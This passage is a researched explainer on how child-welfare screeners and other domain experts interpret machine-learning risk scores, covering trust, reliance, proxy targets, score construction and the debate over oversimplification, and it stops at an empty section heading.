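# How domain experts use machine-learning predictions: trust, disagreement and oversimplification

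## Who acts on these predictions, and what makes them hard to use

A machine-learning model is a program that uses records of past cases to estimate how likely some event is in a new one. Agencies, courts, hospitals and universities increasingly show these estimates to the people who make their decisions, such as social workers choosing whether to send an investigator to a family, judges setting bail, doctors ordering tests and admissions officers reading applications. In most of these settings the professional, not the model, makes the decision, and must first work out how to interpret the estimate.

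The professionals who act on these predictions are domain experts, meaning people trained in the field of the decision, such as social work, law or medicine, but not in machine learning. They often do not know how far to trust a prediction or what to do when it contradicts their own judgement, and they often worry that a single number oversimplifies a complicated case.

In *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), "non-experts" are people who have never screened a report of child abuse. The study was of child-welfare workers in Colorado whose county was introducing a risk model, but one of its tests used twelve "non-experts" who were data scientists and social scientists. The data scientists presumably knew far more about models than the social workers did, so a reader who takes "non-expert" to mean "untrained in machine learning" will get the two groups the wrong way round. Zytek's doctoral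 thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), avoids the problem by using the term "decision-makers" instead.

Patients and other members of the public usually have neither kind of training. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), lay users of a diabetes-risk display wanted more personal advice on what to do next. Findings about patients may not apply to social workers, who read scores about other people's families and already know the options.

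### How a team screens a report

American child-protection agencies received 4.365 million reports of suspected abuse or neglect in fiscal year 2024 and accepted 47.1 percent of them for a response, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Workers called screeners make this choice. They can screen a report in, which sends it for investigation (or, in some places, a milder alternative), or screen it out, which means recording it and taking no further action.

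The hotline's decision is the first in a long series. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) follows the series from the hotline onward. An investigator tests the allegations, a court may remove the child from home, and an agency finds a placement and later considers whether the child can go back. Agencies know least about a child at the hotline stage, and hotline staff have little time to find out more.

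Zytek and her co-authors worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. Reports to the hotline there go to a supervisor, who can order an investigation at once if a child seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Most reports go to a team of screeners the next day. The team spends five to ten minutes on each, mostly reviewing the details and weighing what raises the risk (a very young child, an adult with a criminal record) against what lowers it (a trusted adult nearby, a mother who has taken steps to keep an aggressive partner away). The decision takes a minute or two of discussion.

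At this meeting, the team also sees the model's risk score, which runs from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher estimated probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. If the team screens the report in, an investigator visits the home and interviews people. Otherwise, the county keeps a record and takes no further action unless someone reports the family again, though the team can offer services in the meantime.

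*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the meeting in more detail, based on a randomised trial of the same kind of tool in an unnamed Colorado county. Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning. One member looked up records while another typed notes. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score for every child in the report and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to screen in the report. Teams screened in about 30 percent of reports.

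Five to ten minutes may be slightly low in general. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports, and found that workers spent an average of just over 12 minutes per report, with a range of 1 to 40. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on their initial deliberation.

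Other counties show the score to different people. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors see it and decide which cases need closer scrutiny, according to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, intake staff can consult a score as they make more than 80 screening decisions a day, but Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) stresses that investigators never see it.

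### Two kinds of error, and a small example

Screeners can make two kinds of error. If they screen out a case of real abuse, a false negative, the child goes on suffering and in extreme cases dies. If they screen in a family where there is no abuse, a false positive, they can cause lasting distress to parents and children and damage the parents' finances, careers and social standing. The second error could affect many families. Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that about 37 percent of American children go through an investigation before adulthood. Agencies don't have the staff to avoid the first error by visiting everyone.

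Suppose a model estimates the probability that a child will be removed from home within two years. This event is its prediction target. The model uses two pieces of information, called factors: the child's age and the number of earlier reports about the family. It gives five children a probability of 20 percent and another five a probability of 60 percent. Two years later, the authorities have removed one child from the first group and three from the second.

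These probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match what happened. One of the five children at 20 percent was removed, as were three of the five at 60 percent. If the county flags every child at 60 percent, it has two false positives (flagged children who stayed at home) and one false negative (the removed child it did not flag), measured against the target.

A separate question is how well the model ranks the children. For this, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pair each of the four removed children with each of the six who stayed at home, which makes 24 pairs. The removed child has the higher probability in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the removed child has the lower probability in 2. Ties count as half:

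AUC = (12 + ½ × 10) / 24 ≈ 0.71

Random guessing would give 0.5 on average and perfect ranking would give 1. Grimon and Mills report 0.76 for the Colorado model and 0.72 for Allegheny's.

If the model halved all its estimates, so that 20 percent became 10 and 60 percent became 30, the children would stay in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.71, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. A respectable AUC therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

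The example also measures errors by whether a child was removed from home, whereas screeners care about abuse. An abused child may never be removed, so investigating a case that counts as a "false positive" may still be a good decision.

Real removals are much rarer than in the example, too. In the Colorado trial, a score of 1 meant a removal probability below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. If those figures are right, slightly more than half of the children with the highest score will still be at home two years later. A screener who reads 15 out of 20 as "75 percent" overestimates the probability more than fivefold. This mistake is plausible because the workers seem to have discussed only the score, even though the tool also displayed the probability.

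### Seven challenges, of which four appeared

Before turning to screeners, Zytek and her co-authors reviewed 55 papers on applications of machine learning and ways of explaining models. They used these papers to list seven challenges that make a prediction hard to use.

| Challenge | What troubles the user | Seen among the screeners? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust | Doubts that the prediction is sound | Yes |
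| Difficulty reconciling disagreement | Has no way forward when the prediction and their own judgement differ | Yes |
| Unclear prediction target | Does not know what the number measures or how it bears on the decision | Yes |
| Ethical concerns | Fears bias, or the reduction of a complex case to one output | Yes |
| Unclear consequences | Cannot tell what will follow from acting on the prediction | No |
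| Lack of accountability | Does not know who answers for the decision, or has no protection from blame | No |
| Unhelpful prediction target | Receives a prediction that is irrelevant to the decision | No |

The last column comes from a simulated session. The 19 screeners formed three teams of the usual size, and each team worked through seven to nine real reports that the county had already handled. They had their normal information plus the score, discussed each case for five to ten minutes, and made a decision. They then answered questions about how they had used the score.

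All three teams had reservations. Zytek and colleagues inferred that the teams lacked trust in the score because they tended to disregard it when it went against their intuition. When asked whether one score had made them reconsider, a team said it had not, and that they were surprised it was so low. Strictly speaking, this is evidence about reliance (how far a decision follows the prediction) rather than trust (the belief that the prediction is sound). A team can trust a score without following it. Grimon and Mills point out that state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency. In such a case, a team would have to investigate even if it fully believed a low score.

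The teams had no settled procedure for when they disagreed with the score. Sometimes they ignored it, and sometimes they looked for a justification. One team, puzzled by a high score, reviewed the family's history again. Looking for a justification is arguably what a county would hope for. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the study's senior author, says in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) that domain experts are less interested in how machine learning works than in why the model's prediction differs from their intuition.

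The prediction target was unclear to one team, who told Zytek and colleagues that they understood too little about the score's meaning to use it properly. The same problem arose outside that study's artificial setting. Eiermann and colleagues report that a worker in the Douglas County transcripts, faced with a score of 12, called it "a very neutral number" and admitted not knowing what it meant.

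The 2021 study lists oversimplification as an ethical concern, alongside bias, because screeners feared that colleagues might look at the number and stop thinking. Complaints about oversimplification predate the study. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications, 28 of them about predicting future maltreatment, and recounts criticism that such algorithms are too reductive and ignore context. Those critics object to what a model leaves out, whereas the screeners were worried about how people would use its predictions, which a better model would not obviously fix.

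The paper's explanations for why three of the challenges did not appear vary in quality. According to the paper, unclear consequences did not trouble the screeners because their training covers what follows from a screening decision, and they did not want to leave that understanding to a model. This explanation seems right. Accountability was reportedly not a problem because it always rests with the humans. The Douglas County transcripts give some reason to doubt this, since people who remain accountable may well feel they have to justify ignoring a score. In one discussion, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to screen out "because of the score".

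The paper dismisses three problems, and its case is weakest for the unhelpful prediction target. It argues that the developers built the model specifically to provide relevant information, but that is a developer's reason, and Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the model's development, co-wrote the paper. A team that does not know what a score measures also cannot easily object that it measures the wrong thing. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) does find this problem elsewhere, describing child-welfare workers who may be concerned with immediate danger while the tool predicts the long-term risk of another report.

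Their list has eleven challenges, drawn from fieldwork in an English programme to prevent falls among older people, a review of 22 long-running studies and workshops with 15 practitioners. Some of these challenges would never arise in a session where researchers give every team a score. In one hospital, for instance, overworked nurses had no time to print the tool's output, so the doctors rarely saw it. The seven challenges of 2021 mostly concern users who already have the prediction, but tools can fail well before a prediction reaches the user.

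The session was also small. It took place in one county, and the 19 screeners answered in teams, so it yielded only three sets of answers. Four of the five remarks that the paper quotes as evidence for the four challenges come from the same team. More importantly, the researchers recorded what screeners said about the score but did not measure how well they made decisions with it. In her 2025 thesis, Zytek still listed a formal evaluation in deployment as future work. The session is decent evidence that these difficulties exist, but it shows very little about how common or harmful they are.

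### Courts, hospitals and admissions offices

Zytek and her co-authors expected the challenges to vary with the setting, and they listed five factors for comparing settings: the degree of automation, the time available for a decision, the user's technical expertise, the user's domain expertise, and the risk attached to a mistake. In child-welfare screening, the model only supplies extra information, the team has minutes to decide, its members know a lot about children but little about models, and a mistake carries high risk.

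A judge who is given a score for a defendant's likelihood of reoffending closely matches this description, except that opposing lawyers can challenge the judge's decision. One legal expert told Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score. Accountability is therefore a concern in court, though it seemed irrelevant in Larimer County.

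Clinicians, like social workers, have domain expertise and make high-risk decisions, but they are more used to working with data. They may have seconds to decide in an emergency or hours before a planned procedure. University admissions officers typically have longer with a file and can return to it. Their mistakes can deprive an applicant of a place but don't put anyone in physical danger.

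## How a case becomes one score, and what the score leaves out

### From records to a probability

The score that Colorado screeners see comes from a model that uses an agency's files to estimate whether a child will be removed from home. Grimon and Mills report that the developers fitted the model to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report to a hotline. For each record, the developers knew what the agency had on file when the report came in and whether the authorities removed the child within the next two years.

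Grimon and Mills do not name their county, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies it as Larimer, so their model is very probably the one that Zytek and colleagues studied. It uses 461 factors, such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and their outcomes, and past court involvement. The developers left out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. For the 29 percent of children in the trial whose families had no such history, the score was based on far less information.

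The model is a form of logistic regression. This method gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors, and turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the factors, the b's are the weights and p is the estimated probability of removal. In an invented example, b₀ is −4, being an infant adds 1 to the total, and each report in the past year adds 0.5. An infant with three recent reports then has a total of −1.5, which gives a probability of 18 percent. A ten-year-old with three recent reports has a total of −2.5 and a probability of 8 percent. A ten-year-old with no recent reports has a probability of about 2 percent.

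With hundreds of factors, ordinary logistic regression tends to pick up accidents of the old records that will not recur in new ones. The Colorado developers used a variant called the LASSO, which adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A factor keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight costs, and many weights fall to exactly zero. Building a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, started with 451 candidate factors and ended with 126. In Colorado, the designers agreed with the county not to disclose which factors their model kept.

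On the Allegheny records, a weighted sum predicted about as well as more elaborate methods. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared four methods. The LASSO, which produces a weighted sum, reached an AUC of 0.760. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine hundreds of decision trees and can pick up interactions between factors, reached 0.763 and 0.758. Ordinary logistic regression reached 0.640. The developers chose the LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to install and debug. If the score oversimplifies a case, the formula is probably a small part of the reason and the records a larger part.

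The AUC of 0.72 that Grimon and Mills give for Allegheny comes from an internal county report and may refer to a different version or sample. The county's first published figure, between 0.77 and 0.78, was too high because the developers had divided some groups of siblings between the records used to fit the model and the records used to test it. Siblings share a family history, so the test partly reused information the model had already been fitted to. For the second version, the developers kept all the children named in a report in the same set of records.

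### From a probability to a rank

The developers next replaced each probability with a score. They ranked the children by probability and divided the list into 20 equal groups, so each score covers five percent of the children. A score of 20 means that a child is in the top five percent.

A rank shows which children are at higher risk, but not how much higher. In the Colorado tool, a score of 20 is only one third higher than a score of 15, but the probability of removal is about 3.4 times as high (48 percent compared with 14 percent). Each extra point adds about one percentage point on average between 1 and 15, and almost seven between 15 and 20. The difference between scores of 4 and 7 therefore matters very little, whereas the probability may well double between 17 and 20.

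Grimon and Mills say that the workers in the trial knew the relationship was uneven, but the workers seem to have discussed only the rank.

This habit matters most for scores that sound moderate. A child with a score of 12, which a Douglas County worker called neutral, ranks above 55 percent of children. But on the trial's scale, the probability of removal at 12 is below 14 percent, so the tool predicts that removal is unlikely. Eiermann and colleagues found that workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. Ignoring the middle scores is partly sensible, since they differ little in probability. It is harder to see why workers should pay so much more attention to a very low score than to a middling one, since the two are only some percentage points apart.

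The same rank can also correspond to different risks in different places. A score of 20 corresponds to 48 percent in Colorado, but in Vaithianathan and colleagues' Allegheny test data, about 55 percent of children with that score were later placed outside the home. A screener who moved between the two counties would have to relearn what the scores mean.

### One number for a whole family

The average report in the Colorado trial named 2.24 children, and each child gets a score. Colorado teams can see every child's score, whereas Allegheny screeners see only the highest, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Showing only the highest score is reasonable because an investigator visits the household, and one child in danger is enough to justify the visit.

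But taking the highest score also pushes up the scores of larger families. Fifteen percent of children score 18 to 20. If a report names two children whose scores are unrelated, the chance that at least one scores 18 or more is 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent. With four children, it is 48 percent. Siblings' scores are highly correlated, so the real effect is smaller. This effect is still the most likely reason that 24 percent of Allegheny reports met the criteria for "high risk" in the tool's second version, even though only 15 percent of children receive the scores those criteria required.

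When Allegheny first deployed its tool, in August 2016, the displayed score left out even more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a software fault in the tool, describes two models. One estimated the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the probability of re-referral, meaning a new report about the same child. For every child, the tool converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children.

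Consider two invented families, each with a baby and a nine-year-old:

| Family and child | Removal score | Re-referral score | Score the screener sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, baby | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| Family A, nine-year-old | 8 | 10 | 19 |
| Family B, baby | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Family B, nine-year-old | 9 | 19 | 19 |

The baby in Family A has a high estimated probability of removal. Neither child in Family B does, and the 19 there reflects the chance that someone will report the nine-year-old again, perhaps because his parents are fighting over custody and keep calling the hotline about each other. The display would also be the same if every score in the table were 19.

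The county's rules nonetheless treated these families differently. If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Only Family A would get this label. A screener who knew the rule could work out that Family B's 19 must come from the re-referral model, but one who didn't would see the same number lead to different obligations for no visible reason.

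The tool also took the higher of two risks that applied under opposite decisions. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) defines the removal score as the risk of placement "if the referral is screened-in", whereas the re-referral model concerned children whose reports the county had screened out.

The county dropped the re-referral model in the second version. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that its high scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations that produce frequent calls about one issue. Black children are also more overrepresented in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to give them higher scores. Screening staff were less convinced that the high-scoring cases should be investigated, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that the re-referral score added nothing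 to the removal score.

The tool has changed in other ways since 2016:

| Version | In use from | Source of the score | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | Highest removal or re-referral score of any child | Removal score of 18 or more: screening out needs a supervisor's approval |
| 2 | November or December 2018 | Highest removal score of any child; the type of allegation becomes a factor | A "high-risk" message replaces scores of 18 to 20 if a child is 16 or younger; a "low-risk" message replaces scores of 10 or less if every child is at least 12 |
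| 3 | 2019 | As in Version 2, with the model updated after the available data changed | From October 2019, the "low-risk" message covers scores up to 12 if every child is at least 7 |

Allegheny County (2019) dates the start of Version 2 to December 2018, while Rittenhouse and colleagues date it to November. They also date the model update to January 2019 but treat Version 3 as in place from July. Version 3 was the latest when they wrote in June 2023, and the county's April 2024 review describes essentially the same rules. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number.

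The messages simplify the case further than the number did. When a report triggers the high-risk message, the screener no longer learns whether the score was 18 or 20. The rules also change sharply between neighbouring scores. A screener who sees a 17 has full discretion, but at 18 the software sets the decision to "screen in", which stands unless a supervisor changes it.

### What the score does not contain

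Nothing in the new allegation affects a Colorado child's score. The text of new reports never reaches the state servers where the model runs, so the developers could not use it. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, a teacher reports that a five-year-old came to school with a bruise on her arm, that she often has bruises, and that her mother became aggressive when asked about it. The child's score would have been the same if the teacher had called about a missing winter coat instead.

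The first Allegheny version also did not use the allegation. Its developers suspected that this had hurt the tool's credibility, because screeners had long treated the allegation as a main reason for their decisions. Version 2 uses the category of the allegation, such as truancy, physical maltreatment or a caregiver's substance abuse. This is a big improvement, but the category doesn't record how old a bruise is or whether a neighbour made the report out of worry or spite.

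The score also leaves out the reasons behind it. One child might score 15 because she is an infant whose father has just been in jail, and another because of a long list of old reports. Workers in the Colorado trial knew what kinds of information the model used but were given no explanation of individual scores. One team in Larimer County told Zytek and her colleagues that they wished they knew how the score had come about. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services recounts an interview study by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) in which some Allegheny screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved.

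The display also doesn't show how reliable the estimate is. A probability of 14 percent expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the child, but it can be based on a thick file or an almost empty one. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool sets a factor to zero when its data are missing, so a family with missing records can look like a family without problems. The developers partly addressed this by adding separate factors that mark missing data. The choice of model also matters, because methods with nearly the same AUC identified different Allegheny families as high-risk.

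### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Screeners want to know whether a child is in danger. No agency has a complete record of danger, so developers predict a proxy, a stand-in that agencies do record. Grimon and Mills defend removal from the home as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data, but acknowledge that it involves some discretion.

The Allegheny model predicts court-ordered removal as a stand-in for harm, but on its current page the county tells the public that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

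Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm. Abuse that nobody discovers does not lead to removal. A court may remove one child but leave another, who was in similar danger, with a capable grandmother. Agencies also watch some families more closely than others. The Allegheny factors include jail and juvenile probation records, the use of behavioural health services, the poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid for the child's birth. These factors may reflect hardship that endangers children, but they may also reflect how much contact a family has had with public agencies, and more contact gives those agencies more chances to notice a problem and act. Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a valid concern that models of this kind predict how the system responds instead of the underlying risk.

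Past screening decisions also shape the data. To fit and test the removal model, the developers used 45,801 of 82,211 records, those of children whose reports the county had investigated. They could not observe what an investigation would have led to in the other cases. The model's predictions are therefore based on the least evidence for the kinds of report that screeners used to dismiss, where a second opinion might be most useful.

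To test the proxy, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked Allegheny reports to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. They used odds ratios to compare children in high-risk reports with other reported children. An odds ratio of 1 means that a hospital visit was equally likely in both groups, and a higher ratio means that it was more likely in the high-risk group. The ratio was 1.73 for injuries of any kind, 1.46 for injuries classed as abusive and 1.71 for suicide-related visits. As a check, they also calculated the ratio for cancer, which a model of child abuse should not predict. It was 1.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.61. That interval includes 1, so the groups may not have differed.

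They conclude that the tool identifies the risk of abuse-related injuries only, but their results by race do not support "only". For children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so this may be chance, or the score may reflect something broader than abuse, such as general disadvantage or heavier use of hospitals. For Black children, the score had no clear link with cancer, as expected, but its link with abusive injury was weak, at 1.23.

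Although removal is an imperfect proxy for harm, children with higher scores do tend to suffer more harm. In the Allegheny data, each additional point was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children. Grimon and Mills, using hospital records that the Colorado developers did not have, also found that children with higher scores later had more of the injuries and other conditions that researchers associate with maltreatment. They looked at children whose scores the teams had not seen, so the teams' reactions to the score cannot explain the pattern.

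Proxies cause the same problem in other fields. Models for the courts usually predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again, which depends on policing as well as on crime. In medicine, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how American hospitals used predicted healthcare costs to choose patients for extra care. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The model predicted costs well, but cost was a poor measure of need.

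### Risk and benefit

Suppose that the model did predict harm itself, and did so perfectly. The score would still not tell a team whom to investigate, because a family at high risk is not necessarily one that an investigation would help. The benefit of an investigation is a difference between two risks:

benefit = P(harm without an investigation) − P(harm with an investigation)

One family might have a 40 percent probability of serious harm, which an investigation would lower only to 38 percent, perhaps because the agency already knows the family well and has offered everything it can. Another might have a 15 percent probability, which an investigation would lower to 5 percent. A risk score ranks the first family higher, but investigating the second would prevent five times as much harm.

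Estimating the difference an investigation would make to a family is much harder than estimating the family's risk. Each family in the records either had an investigation or did not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same family. Screeners in Larimer County had the same problem when they asked Zytek and colleagues for explanations of what could change to reduce a child's risk. The model could not provide these because its weights are based on which factors accompany removals, not on what causes them.

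Removal, as a prediction target, reflects only part of the benefit an investigation can bring. A removal means that a court found the danger serious enough to act, so a family with a high score may be one where an investigation would change something. But a family that needs addiction treatment or better housing, with no question of removal, could benefit a great deal from an investigation and still score low. Removal also harms some children, so the change isn't always an improvement.

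Screeners can consider whether an investigation would help. Their training before the Colorado trial included the case of a child with a long history, and so probably a high score, whose new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The team should screen out that report. Grimon and Mills think workers did weigh the benefit of investigating in practice, because children's outcomes improved without more investigations of high-scoring children. De-Arteaga and colleagues say screeners should also consider the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family, which the score does not cover.

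### The case against a single score

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan extend several of these points into a general argument against using machine learning to predict what individuals will do or experience and then basing decisions about them on those predictions. They list seven flaws that recur across such systems, and Allegheny's tool is one of their examples. Three of the flaws apply directly here: a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, the measured target often differs from what people care about, and social outcomes are hard to predict accurately. They argue that the seven flaws undermine the usual justification for such systems, that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Since the flaws recur, they think developers should have to show that a particular system avoids them. The argument is strongest where the prediction settles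 the decision, and weaker where a team can discuss the score and decide to do something else.

People who are scored raise a different complaint. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) takes its title from a participant's reaction. The researchers asked members of the public to judge hypothetical automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. Some participants objected to being compared with statistical groups at all, however accurate the comparison, because they wanted someone to consider their own circumstances. The study concerned automated decisions, and child-welfare teams do consider the family's circumstances. But a parent who learns that the agency had a score on file may well feel the same way.

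In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) use the notes that child-welfare workers write over the life of a case to argue that risk models favour what is easy to count. The notes show risk rising and falling as circumstances change, whereas a score treats it as a fixed property of the family. They also show parents under heavy surveillance and with little say in decisions, which makes the system itself a source of risk that no factor about the family can capture. The researchers warn against trying to fix this by feeding the notes into the model, since the notes have their own gaps and biases.

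Workers' own complaints are narrower. Eiermann and colleagues found no opposition in principle to using such tools. When a decision differed from the score, workers explained that the model relied heavily on history and on particular factors, and that it lacked context. These criticisms are correct, at least in Colorado. Workers can also use them to justify a decision the team had already made, and it isn't always possible to tell from the transcripts alone whether a criticism shaped the decision or was only used to justify it afterwards.

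There is experimental evidence that a score can change how much people care about a risk as well as how large they believe it is. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a study in which 2,140 members of the public played the part of officials. A judge deciding on pretrial release should weigh the risk that a defendant will offend against the defendant's liberty, and an official deciding on a government loan should weigh the risk of default against the good the loan would do. Participants who saw a risk assessment became more sensitive to increases in risk in the pretrial task. In the loan task they became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. These changes counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions.

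If screeners react the same way, a prominent risk score could draw their attention away from the distress an investigation causes. But the participants were lay people with no colleagues to argue with, so the effect may be a different size in a screening team.

### The case for statistical prediction

Defenders of scores can draw on much older research. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule weighs it. He reviewed about 20 studies and found that the rule matched or beat the expert in nearly all of them.

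*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later confirmed the pattern by combining 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Rules were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equal in the rest.

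Part of the explanation is that a rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a tired screener may not, and two screeners may differ. Rules can also take their weights from the outcomes of past cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny County did not tell its screeners what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so the screeners had almost no chance to learn this way. Without such feedback, years of experience may increase people's confidence more than their accuracy.

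Meehl also identified the standard exception, now known as the broken-leg case. Suppose a rule predicts from a man's past habits that he will go to the cinema this evening. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. In Colorado, the allegation could justify such an exception in every case, since the team has heard it and the model has no access to it. But people tend to make exceptions too often, and each unwarranted one loses some of the rule's advantage.

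Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends its tool by pointing to the inconsistent decisions that different screeners made before it was introduced. They sent an investigator in nearly half of the lowest-risk cases and sent nobody in a quarter of the highest-risk cases. These figures are weaker evidence against the screeners than they seem, because the county sorted the cases with a similar model and the comparison assumes that model's estimates are correct. A screener who rightly responded to a serious allegation in a family without a history would be counted as having investigated a low-risk case. Still, the screeners' superior knowledge is unlikely to fully explain why they dismissed a quarter of the cases with the highest estimated probability of removal.

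The argument that a score reduces information overload seems stronger. Allegheny screeners could look up hundreds of pieces of information about everyone named in a report. The county required them to review what was relevant, but it gave them little guidance on how to combine it and could not tell whether they had looked. Someone with a few minutes for each report has to ignore most of that information, whereas the score combines records by the same rule in every case. Discussion notes from the Colorado trial suggest that teams with access to the score focused more on family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances, which the model covers poorly. If that reading is right, simplifying the history left teams more attention for the rest of the case.

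What would replace the score also matters. According to the county's review, about two thirds of American states use a version of a tool called Structured Decision Making, for which workers fill in a form by hand. Such a form must be short, often calls for subjective answers and is open to mistakes. The review describes a Californian study that compared the seven percent of children rated riskiest by a machine-learning model with the seven percent rated riskiest by the form. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of the form's group. The figures for confirmed allegations were 33.0 and 12.8 percent. The model clearly outperformed the form on both measures, but both are decisions by child-protection agencies and so have the same proxy problem. The study does not show that the model would outperform a team of experienced screeners.

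### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute comes from people addressing different questions. Meehl's evidence shows that rules predict a specified outcome at least as well as experts do, but not that the outcome is the right one or that the decision should depend mainly on a prediction. Even if a model beat every screener in Colorado at predicting removals, Wang and her co-authors could still be right that removal is a poor guide to whom the county should visit. And even if removal is a flawed proxy, unaided screeners may not judge danger any better.

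Critics also tend to compare the score with a full understanding of the family, while defenders compare it with a hurried meeting and a file that nobody has time to read. At the hotline, the defenders' comparison is more realistic, because most of the detail in the casenotes that Saxena and colleagues studied does not exist yet. Once a caseworker has known a family for months, a score made from old records adds much less, and the charge of oversimplification is stronger.

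The remaining disagreement is partly an empirical one about how people behave once they have a score. The Larimer County screeners feared that their colleagues would stop thinking, while the defenders expect that people will be freer to think when they don't have to search the records. Who is right probably depends partly on the rules for using the score. A Colorado team can ignore a 19, but in Allegheny the same score normally sets the software to "screen in", which brings the prediction much closer to being the decision.

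One compromise would be to show several risk scores for different possible outcomes, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services has suggested. Separate scores would make clear which outcome each number refers to and prevent the confusion between removal and re-referral that the first version caused. They would still not take the allegation into account or estimate the benefit of an investigation. They would also give screeners more to read and reconcile in the same few minutes, which is part of the problem the single score was meant to solve.

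## When users trust a score, and when they should

An oversimplified score can do more harm the more closely people follow it. Researchers have often studied this by asking people how much they trust a model, but trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that his suggestion is the best available, or trust him in general and turn down one particular suggestion.

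A screener who fully believes a score of 19 may still rightly vote to screen the report out, for instance because it repeats an allegation that an investigator looked into last week. More generally, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that trusting a prediction differs from following it whenever the model's objective leaves out some of the good and bad consequences of the decision. Many studies nonetheless treat following a prediction as trusting it.

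How much people say they trust an AI system only roughly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust and reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the system's advice, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

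### Measuring appropriate reliance

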